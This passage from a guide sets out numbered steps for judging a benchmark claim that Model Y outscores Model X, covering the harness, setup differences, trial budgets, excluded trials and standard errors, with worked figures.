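1. Find the claim. The 66% may be meant to show the best that Model Y can do, or that it beats other models under equal conditions. If the report states no claim, the reader can conclude only that some configuration of Model Y got this score on these tasks.

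2. Find the boundary. If the developer used its own coding product, the score belongs to the model and harness together. If the report does not name the harness, treat the score as a result for an unknown complete system. Model Y can still have solved the tasks as part of that system, but the score does not show that it is the better model.

3. Compare the two setups line by line, including the task versions and scoring rules. Any difference could account for part of the five points. If one setup is missing, both scores may be accurate, but the ranking of the models has no support.

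4. Check the budget. In the record for Model X, 41 trials stopped at a limit, so a larger budget could add at most 4.1 points if it left the other trials unchanged. If Model Y's budget is missing, its 66% still shows what the system can do at some price. The reader cannot tell whether it is more efficient, and cannot take the score as a ceiling.

5. Count the excluded trials. If Model Y succeeded in 627 of 950 trials and the developer dropped 50, the rate over all 1,000 lies between 62.7% and 67.7%. If the report does not say how many trials the developer dropped, the 66% describes only the trials it kept.

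6. Check the error. If both scores have a standard error of 2.8 points and the errors are independent, the difference has one of about 4.0, so a five-point lead could easily be chance. Results files for both models allow a more sensitive comparison. If the differences between their averages on each task have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the lead is more than twice as large. If the report gives no error but does give the number of tasks, the reader can use √(p(1 − p)/n) with n as the number of tasks. For 61% on 200 independent tasks this is about 3.4 points, however many times the evaluator ran each one. If the number of tasks is missing too, the 66% describes only what happened in that test, and the reader cannot tell whether Model Y would keep its lead on similar tasks.
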